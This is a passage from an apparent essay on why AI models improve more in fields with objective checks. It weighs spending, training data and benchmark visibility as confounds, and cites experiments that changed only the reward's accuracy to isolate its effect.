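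Developers spend most on the abilities they expect to be valuable, and code is both valuable to customers and useful in their own research. Differences in spending could explain why Astra and Fable have different strengths among fields that are equally checkable. But investment depends partly on whether a field has an objective check. A lab may put money into mathematics because it has a verifier there and expects the money to produce results. It can also create more training data by using the verifier to select correct solutions. Comparing only fields with equal budgets and equal data would therefore remove some of the effect of the check along with the effects of money and data.

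Hong and colleagues note, as Wei does, that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade. If a model improved equally at writing date functions and at answering upset customers, a chart would show the first improvement within days but might never show the second. Measuring skills that are hard to grade can take a lot of work. Hackenburg and colleagues needed 18,978 conversations to measure persuasion. Models may be better or worse than people assume at other skills that nobody has measured.

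The cleanest way to separate the effect of the check from these other causes is to train the same model on the same problems and change only the score. When Arunkumar and colleagues did this with explanations of access decisions, the exact reward led to clearly better explanations than the flawed one. Data, budget and visibility can't explain the difference, because they were the same in both runs. In Zhang's experiment with short programs, however, leaky and thorough tests produced almost identical results. Both experiments used small models on narrow tasks, so we can't infer from them how much of the gap between Astra's ability in mathematics and its grasp of vague requests comes from the quality of the score.
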